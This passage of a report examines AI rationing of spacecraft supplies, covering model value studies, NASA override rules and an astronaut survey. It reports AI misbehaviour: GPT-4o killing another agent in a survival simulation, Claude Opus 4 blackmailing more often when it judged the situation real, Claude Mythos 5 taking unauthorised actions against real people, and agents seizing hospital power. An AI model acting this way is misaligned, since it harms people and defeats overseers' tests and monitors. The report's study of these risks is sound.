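The medical estimate is the same in both cases, so only the values determine whether this person gets oxygen. If the software withheld the set from a crew member who needed it, engineers could also tell what to fix. An estimate that was far too low would suggest a problem with the sensors or the model, while a high estimate would mean the values were probably wrong.

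Engineers could use the same method to look for hidden favouritism before launch. Suppose the software gives a pilot oxygen whenever the chance of need is above 10%, but gives it to a scientist only when the chance is above 40%. By the formula, it treats missing the pilot's need as nine times as bad as wasting the oxygen, but missing the scientist's need as only one and a half times as bad. It therefore places six times as much weight on the pilot's need, even if nobody instructed it to. Engineers could detect this from the software's answers alone.

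Models don't always follow the values they are given. GPT-5.4 kept close to the ratios that Yamin and colleagues requested. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 shifted toward them but not far enough, and GPT-5-mini barely shifted at its minimum reasoning setting. When the researchers stated no ratio, the models' implied values varied widely, even between reasoning settings of the same model. Switching a model to a faster setting during an emergency could therefore change who gets oxygen.

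Most of the models' probabilities were also inaccurate as percentages, even though they ranked patients well. Of the patients a model gives a 20% chance of an emergency, for example, 5% or 50% might actually have one. A hospital can compensate by reviewing past cases to find the threshold that works best for its model. A space agency has few real shortages to learn from, so it would have to rely on simulations and medical data from the ground.

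### Choosing between two patients

If two people are both certain to need the last breathing set, the choice between them depends only on values. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how nine AI models and several groups of people made similar choices. Each question described two patients and asked which should get the only available kidney.

In one experiment, the patients differed in age, alcohol use and number of dependents. When only age or drinking differed, the models generally chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. They were less consistent about dependents. Most people favoured the patient with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer.

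Another experiment used eight types of patient, each young or old, a rare or frequent drinker, and either healthy or with skin cancer in remission. The 289 human participants generally put age ahead of drinking, but might still choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Many models put drinking first. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or cancer history. On a spacecraft, that rule would always count against the oldest astronaut, even one who was much more likely to survive.

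The models' choices closely matched people's when one patient was better placed in every respect. When people disagreed among themselves, the models often chose the patient most people had rejected. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, and less to how long each patient had been waiting. In a crew, giving weight to future working hours would favour whoever was most useful to the mission, which is close to what Anderson fears.

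The models' choices also varied much less than people's. Across one set of questions, people chose against the majority 17% of the time, while the eight models with reported figures went against their own usual choice between 0.2% and 6% of the time. When Dickerson and colleagues offered a coin toss as a third option, the models rarely took it, while people used it across most of the questions. Consistency makes software easier to test before a flight. But healthy adults in a crew may have almost equal claims to supplies, and a model that always favours the same person would turn a tiny difference into a fixed ranking. Engineers could avoid this by having the program draw lots, without using the model, whenever the claims are close.

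Training a model on people's choices makes its choices more like theirs. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested how well they predicted the same people's other decisions. The best, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% to 77% correct, about the same as a simple decision tree. The trained models also began to toss coins, but mostly on questions where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had tossed a coin.

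DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs a programme called In the Moment on a similar problem in battlefield triage, where experts may disagree about which casualty to treat first. It aims to match an algorithm's decisions to those of trusted human decision-makers.

A space agency would have to choose whose decisions an AI model should copy. The crew is an obvious candidate, but four astronauts would each have to answer about 990 questions to match the number of examples in the kidney study. They would also have a personal stake in every answer about age or occupation.

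### A real emergency may look like a test

All of these results come from staged dilemmas, and models may act differently when the danger is real. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes another simulation, in which two agents each had a little energy and no way to find more. Each could share energy or kill the other agent and take its supply. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials. When the researchers added one sentence saying that the model was a player in a simulation game, it attacked in 17%. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials with or without that sentence. Neither of the two Claude models attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared.

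All the percentages are multiples of a sixth, so each condition probably had only six trials. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials without the sentence and in one with it, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in twelve.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in many more trials. It asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting in the blackmail scenario, whether it was being tested. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of trials where it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% where it wrote that it was being tested. This doesn't prove that the model behaves worse when it believes the stakes are real, because its written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. But it is a reason to be cautious about relying on good behaviour in tests.

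Monitoring a model while it works can catch bad behaviour that its tests missed. The monitor is typically another AI model, which reviews the first model's actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examines models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

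A model may also mistake real people for part of a test. In nine of 43 runs of an AISI cybersecurity exercise with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested.

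An oxygen allocator could also mistake a real shortage for a hypothetical one. In Lin and Abney's scenario, a Mars crew of four has enough oxygen for three, and a model trained on many ethics problems could easily take such a case for another of them. If it then treated the crew as imaginary, its behaviour in earlier tests would not reliably predict its decision.

Engineers could make their tests harder to recognise by leaving out dramatic stories and using the same sensor readings and message formats that the software would receive in flight. They could also check its decisions on ordinary days, outside any test. In DECIDE-SIM, such checks would have caught o4-mini, whose agents took power from hospitals even when they had plenty. But they would have missed Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to share, which killed agents only when power was scarce.

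## Who may decide under present rules, and what do astronauts want?

Present rules leave rationing to people. On the International Space Station, a commander in orbit and a flight director on the ground share the authority. On a NASA flight to the Moon or Mars, the commander would have more of it. Software can run the equipment, but NASA requires that crews be able to overrule it unless taking over would cause a catastrophe. None of these rules mentions rationing by AI, so applying them to that case takes some interpretation.

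### The commander and the flight director

The countries that run the station agreed on a code of conduct for its crews. In 2000, NASA made the code binding on the astronauts it sends by adding it to the regulations in *Space Flight* (1992), part of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under the code, the flight director directs the mission and the commander carries it out on board, following the flight rules. The commander may use "any reasonable and necessary means" consistent with the flight director's authority. This power covers the crew, the equipment and all activity on the station, so it includes the food and water supplies.

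The commander can change the crew's daily routine without asking when there is an emergency or urgent safety work to do. Crew members need the flight director's permission to alter or remove station property, unless someone's immediate safety depends on it. The commander therefore follows mission control's decisions in a slow shortage, but in a fast one the crew can act first and report afterwards.

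The code also bars crew members from giving anyone "undue preferential treatment" in station activities, which would rule out extra water for a friend but presumably not for a patient. They may not use or disclose a colleague's medical information without consent, except when the immediate safety of the crew or station requires it. Anyone who saw a list of water rations could guess that Dan, the astronaut with a kidney condition, was ill, so in a slow shortage a program would probably need his consent before displaying the list.

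A NASA astronaut who wilfully disobeys the station commander's orders can face a fine or up to a year in prison. A ration set by the commander therefore has legal force, which a ration calculated by a program lacks until someone with authority adopts it.

A separate regulation covers NASA missions that neither go to the station nor fly under a commercial licence. It gives the commander "absolute authority" to take whatever action, including physical force, is necessary for the safety and well-being of everyone on board. The commander answers to the flight director in normal conditions but not necessarily in an emergency. On the way to Mars, the commander could clearly order everyone to rest or drink less under this rule, but a duty to protect everyone on board is much harder to read as permission to sacrifice one of them.

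The regulation defines the commander as a trained NASA astronaut, so a program couldn't hold the post. NASA names successors from the crew before each flight, but only its Administrator, or someone the Administrator designates, can decide that a commander is no longer fit to lead. If bad air confused the commander of a Mars ship, the crew might wait 48 minutes for that decision. The Administrator could avoid this delay by designating someone on board before launch.

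### An override with an exception

Before a spacecraft carries NASA crews, the agency certifies that it is safe enough for people, a process called human-rating. Standard 8719.29 (NASA, 2023) sets out the technical requirements. *Human Rated Software Requirements*, a NASA handbook page for software developers, lists 14 that apply to software, including the two most relevant here.

Section 4.4.1 requires that the crew be able to monitor, operate and control the ship's systems wherever this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophe or an early return. This control can be indirect. NASA's explanation gives the example of a throttle, which lets a pilot control an engine without operating each valve.

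A single control would also be enough to regulate cabin oxygen, because everyone breathes the same air. It wouldn't be enough to ration water, because a crew that could only switch the dispenser's program on or off could stop an unfair division but couldn't correct one person's share.

Section 4.4.2 requires that the crew be able to override high-level automation manually, unless switching to manual control would cause a catastrophic event. NASA defines a catastrophic event as one that kills or permanently disables someone on board, or as an unplanned loss of a major part of the ship that could do so.

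The exception would almost never apply to a water dispenser, because switching to filling bottles by hand wouldn't endanger anyone's life. It could apply to an oxygen generator, which also produces hydrogen that can explode if it mixes with the oxygen. If software keeps the gases apart, cutting off that software while the machine is running could be dangerous, so designers might require a safe shutdown before the crew takes over.

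Hatches are the hardest case. Suppose software has closed a hatch on a leaking module with one astronaut still inside, and the other three want to open it. Giving them control of the hatch harms nobody by itself, but opening it might kill all four. On a narrow reading, the exception covers only harm caused by the change of control, so the crew must get control and can then decide whether to open the hatch. On a broad reading, it also covers harm from what the crew might do next, so designers could deny them control.

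The narrow reading fits NASA's wording better, since the exception refers to the transition to manual control. It also better protects the crew's authority. When supplies are too short to keep everyone alive, someone dies whatever the crew does, so the broad reading could remove the override when software was choosing who would live. Each spacecraft program's managers and independent safety and engineering officials decide together how to apply the requirement. They record their decision before flight, and a crew would want to know which reading they had chosen.

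NASA already requires software to start an abort by itself during launch when it detects that the rocket is about to fail catastrophically, because a person couldn't respond in time. That is a precedent for closing valves automatically in a fast leak. But an abort carries the whole crew away from the rocket, so the software doesn't have to choose among crew members.

A rationing program would also have to meet NASA's requirements for critical software, meaning software whose behaviour could lead to a catastrophic event. NASA counts an injury as a permanent disability if it ends a person's career in the job they trained for. If a program could cut Dan's water enough to end his career as an astronaut, it would be critical software, and the ship would need a way to limit the harm if the program went wrong. NASA acknowledges that proving complex software free of hazardous behaviour is very difficult.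 Designers couldn't use emergency breathing masks to make up for an unreliable oxygen controller, because the masks can't count towards the requirement that a ship survive any single failure.

### Autonomous can mean independent of Earth

Under NASA's standard, a spacecraft is autonomous if it can operate without help from Earth, whether people or computers do the work. A crew that measured out its own water without consulting Houston would meet this definition even if it had no software, so a requirement for autonomy can be met without AI.

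*Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024), which NASA calls HEOMD-003, Revision B, sets the rules for ships that will travel beyond low Earth orbit. These ships must be able to perform every function that keeps the crew alive, even when they can't communicate with Earth. They must also have the same manual override, with the same exception. Orion is exempt from these rules because it remains under the older regulation from which NASA copied the 2023 standard's requirements.

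The document allows some flexibility for dangers that develop slowly while a vehicle that can take the crew home is present. A crew near the Moon with a capsule attached might rely on Earth to manage a food shortage, since it could go home. A crew halfway to Mars couldn't go home, so it would need its own means of rationing even though food runs out slowly. The document lets the designers choose the means, which could be software, printed tables or training.

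Bayt also notes that backup computers running the same program can all fail at once under an unexpected condition, and restarting them may take longer than the crew has. The preferred solution is a backup that works differently. If a rationing program miscalculated a share, three computers running it would all produce the same wrong answer, but a simple hand calculation from the tank reading might reveal the mistake.

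Faults must trigger a warning that reaches the crew in time, wherever they are in the ship. This would help if a veto window opens while everyone is asleep. But a program that works as designed and still divides water badly may not register a fault.

### Private flights put the pilots' oxygen first

Commercial flights follow different rules, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Space Flight Requirements* (2006). The operator or flight crew must monitor and control the cabin's gases, pressure, temperature and ventilation. The operator can use another method if it shows during licensing that the method is equally safe, which might allow software to do more of the monitoring and control. The FAA's *Environmental Control and Life Support Systems* gives optional guidance on meeting these rules.

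The regulations require a backup oxygen supply for the flight crew but don't mention one for paying passengers. If the cabin loses pressure, an operator can comply by keeping the flight crew from becoming incapacitated. Rules added in 2024 require backup oxygen for government astronauts who have a safety-critical role, but only emergency training for those who don't.

Present law therefore gives some people priority for oxygen because of their jobs. The likely reason is that a spacecraft without a working pilot could crash into people on the ground, since several of the crew requirements exist so that the vehicle "will not harm the public". This is compatible with Justice Baldwin's view in *Holmes* that a ship must keep the sailors it needs.

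The regulations set no minimum for food or water. They require the operator to tell each passenger in writing about every known hazard that could cause death or serious injury, and to get signed consent. A program that could cut a passenger's oxygen would surely count as such a hazard. Before carrying passengers, the operator must also test the vehicle's hardware and software together in flight.

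### Who would answer for a wrong ration?

Suppose a program gives Dan two litres of water a day instead of three for a month, and his kidneys fail. A doctor may have entered his needs incorrectly, an engineer may have made the program give too much weight to the science, or an official may have certified it without asking how it treated a sick crew member. The commander may know less about the cause than any of them, but under the station's code is "solely accountable" to the flight director for completing the mission's activities.

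Under the deep-space rules, the head of NASA's exploration directorate is accountable for accepting risk. Any exception to the main requirements also needs the signed agreement of NASA's safety chief, chief engineer and chief health officer, and the director of the Johnson Space Center. If they approved a rationing program despite a known weakness, investigators could find out who had accepted it and why.

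On a private flight, passengers and crew must waive claims against the US government, but the waiver doesn't settle whether the operator or the software's maker is at fault. Eurasia Review explains that the Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for their companies' space activities and requires them to authorise and continually supervise those activities. The treaty doesn't prescribe how much a spacecraft's software may do.

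Anderson opens her dissertation with a line from a 1979 IBM training manual saying that a computer can never be held accountable and so must never make a management decision. One of the people she surveyed repeated it. The argument is strong when a program chooses who gets less, because the person who loses is entitled to a justification from someone who can be held responsible. It is weaker when a program closes a valve under a simple rule, because the people who wrote the rule can answer for it, though only in situations they could reasonably have foreseen.

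Finding the cause of Dan's injury would require a good record. NASA's standard requires that data on critical systems be available during and after a mission, but each program chooses what to keep, and there is no requirement for a recorder that survives a crash. Eurasia Review proposes recording the rule, sensor readings, software version and state of supplies behind each choice software makes by itself. In Dan's case, such a log would show whether the program calculated that he needed only two litres, or correctly calculated three and gave one to the experiment.

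One of Anderson's respondents wanted logs to separate what a program calculated when it acted from any explanation it produced afterwards. This matters because a plausible later explanation may not describe what caused the decision. During an emergency, the program could give a brief reason and leave the details for later.

### What astronauts told Anderson

Anderson ran her survey from 11 June to 29 July 2025. She invited 123 people at NASA, 73 from its astronaut office and 50 from its office of analog astronauts, who take part in simulated missions on the ground. Twenty-seven people began the survey and 25 finished it. She calculated the margin of error as

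$$E = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{25}}\sqrt{\frac{123-25}{123-1}} \approx 0.176$$

or about 17.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. The second square root reduces the margin because she reached about a fifth of everyone she could have asked.

The formula assumes a random sample, but the respondents were volunteers, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. Analog astronauts made up 41% of those invited but 63% of respondents. Only eight respondents had flown in space.

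When asked about AI's role in decisions, 16 of the 27 respondents chose collaboration and 14 chose human decisions with AI as a tool, so some must have chosen both. Nobody chose full autonomy, but some people in the two offices might still favour it. If 11 of the 123 did, a random sample of 27 would miss them all about 6% of the time.

Anderson then described four situations:

- In the first, AI maintained the cabin's temperature, pressure and humidity and rationed food and water.
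- The second involved routine checks of fuel, course and equipment.
- In the third, the main carbon dioxide remover failed but the backup was working.
- In the fourth, a micrometeorite punctured the hull and the air was escaping rapidly.

Across the scenarios, respondents most often wanted AI as an assistant carrying out commands under supervision, though answers varied somewhat. They wanted more reliability as the danger increased, and in one scenario 92% wanted the AI to be at least 99% free of errors. As many as 84% wanted it to explain its decisions fully. Nearly all wanted humans to be able to override it at all times, which is stricter than NASA's rule because it allows no exception.

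The first scenario can't show what astronauts think about rationing in particular, because the question required one answer for both temperature control and water rationing. Someone might be happy for AI to control the temperature but not to decide who gets less water. The question also didn't cover oxygen rationing.

Taken literally, a preference for an assistant that waits for commands would be stricter than current practice, because the station's computers already close valves during a leak without waiting for a command. Respondents may have been thinking of newer AI and not considered ordinary automation.

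The number of errors a 99% target allows also depends on what counts as a decision. A program that set rations once a day on an 850-day mission could get them wrong on eight days and still meet the target. If it adjusted them every hour, it could make about 200 mistakes. A useful target would limit the harm as well as the number of errors, because a single wrongly closed oxygen valve might be fatal, while a ration that was off by a tenth of a litre for one day wouldn't matter.

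Respondents disagreed more in their written comments than the percentages suggest. One complained that current AI confidently tells lies, and said a crewmate who did so would never fly. Another would be more comfortable with a system that could be shown to beat human performance, even if it couldn't explain every decision. That test works best for tasks with a clear measure of success, such as finding a broken pump. For rationing, people would have to agree on what a good division is before anyone could show that a program does it better than they do.

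A third respondent would base the acceptable risk on whether AI could kill or injure someone before a person could step in. NASA's standard takes a similar approach to dangerous software. This approach would give AI more freedom with food and water than with hatches, provided someone was checking the rations.

All the respondents wanted to help develop and train the AI they would fly with. This could help them understand how it made decisions, but they would also be helping to write rules that affected their own rations. They gave these opinions in mid-2025, and AI has changed considerably since.

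### Setting the software's authority before launch

Anderson proposes giving AI different amounts of freedom in different parts of the ship. It would remain under close supervision in life support, navigation and emergencies, while more advanced systems could be tested in science. Before using AI for a task, engineers would assess whether it was reliable enough, provided explanations in time and could be overridden effectively.

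The October 2026 analysis in Eurasia Review proposes giving software more authority, but within limits. Before launch, people would specify which actions it may take, which reserves it must not use and which decisions need new approval. Each permission would expire or narrow if the facts it was based on changed. The analysis discusses rovers and spacecraft in general, so the table applies the idea to a crew's supplies.

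| | Station today | Anderson's supervised assistant | Authority set before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| What software may do alone | Close valves and stop fans in a leak or fire | Calculate rations and deadlines | Act within agreed limits, such as making small temporary cuts |
| When a person must approve | Before any change to rations | Before any change to supplies | Before using protected reserves or doing anything irreversible |
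| What people agree beforehand | Flight rules | Reliability targets, explanations and override | Limits, reserves and expiry conditions |
| How it can fail | Advice from Earth comes too late | Nobody is awake, or automation bias leads someone to approve a mistake | Something happens that the limits didn't anticipate |

The software may need little authority, as the earlier water shortage shows. Four people have 150 litres to last 20 days, so equal rations are 1.875 litres each a day. If they drink the normal 2.5 litres each a day for two days while they decide, they have 130 litres left for 18 days, or about 1.81 litres each a day. The delay reduces each person's daily ration by less than a tenth of a litre. That reduction is small enough to justify letting the crew discuss the plan and ask Earth for advice, so a supervised assistant would be enough.

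In a fast leak, people could die while the software waits for approval, so it makes more sense to set its authority before launch. The software could close outside valves immediately but need a person's approval to close a hatch unless it had confirmed that nobody was on the other side. If the sensors that detect people failed, it would lose permission to close hatches. This would protect someone trapped in the module but could endanger everyone else if the crew were unconscious. The designers would have to specify what the software should do in that case.

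Eurasia Review points out that the safe response to lost contact depends on the situation. A rover can stop and wait, but a capsule entering the atmosphere can't. Similarly, software that lost contact with the crew could keep issuing the last approved water ration for a day, but it would have to respond to a leak sooner.

Limits set in advance can turn out to be wrong, as the station's managers found in 2004 when they departed from the 45-day food rule. One of Anderson's respondents doubted that anyone could fully anticipate what the first crews to Mars will face, and so considered a human override essential.

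### What crew members could decide in advance

Crew members could also make some decisions about themselves before launch. In medicine, an advance decision records which treatments a person would accept if they later became unable to say. NASA's health requirements for human-rated missions already include ending treatment, comfort care for the dying and a plan for a crew member's death. An advance decision about supplies could record whether an astronaut would accept less food than the others, or would let the crew see the medical reason for a larger ration.

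Astronauts who offer to take less than a fair share of supplies should be able to change their minds. The station's code lets a crew member who has volunteered for medical research withdraw at any time, without giving a reason or facing discipline, and the same right could apply to these offers. It couldn't cover refusing a necessary cut to the fair share itself, because anyone who refused would be taking supplies from the others.

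Someone who offers to die for the crew needs more protection, because they may change their mind when the oxygen is running out. If a program stored such offers and displayed them during a shortage, the volunteer would be under pressure to go through with it. If it acted on them automatically, it could kill someone who no longer agreed. The program shouldn't store these offers, and anyone who still wanted to volunteer could say so during the shortage.

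### Trials in which software decides without acting

A crew could test a rationing program without letting it control anything. Each day the program would calculate everyone's food and water rations from the ship's real data and record the results, while people continued to set the actual rations. Engineers could then look for mistakes and unintended differences between crew members' rations.

A program that makes one schedule a day would have to run for about 300 days without an error to give good evidence of even the 99% reliability that most respondents wanted. If it made errors 1% of the time, its chance of making none in $n$ independent decisions would be $0.99^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about 300.

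Engineers would still learn little about shortages from three hundred ordinary days. They could therefore tell the program that half the water had leaked away and record how it would divide the rest, while the crew drank as usual. Anderson recommends testing AI in computer simulations, on the space station and in ground habitats such as HERA, where NASA simulates long missions. In a ground habitat, volunteers could also live on a program's rations for a few days under medical supervision. This would show whether they noticed the program's mistakes and were willing to override it, which a trial without consequences can't do.

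The results would apply only to the version engineers had tested. Anderson expects spacecraft AI to keep learning and receiving updates, with regular checks afterwards. One of her respondents would freeze it before launch so that engineers on the ground could test an identical copy. Freezing suits a rationing program better, because an update could unintentionally change someone's share. If engineers found a serious fault during the flight, they could run the corrected version alongside the old one without letting it act, and switch only after it had handled the simulated shortages correctly.
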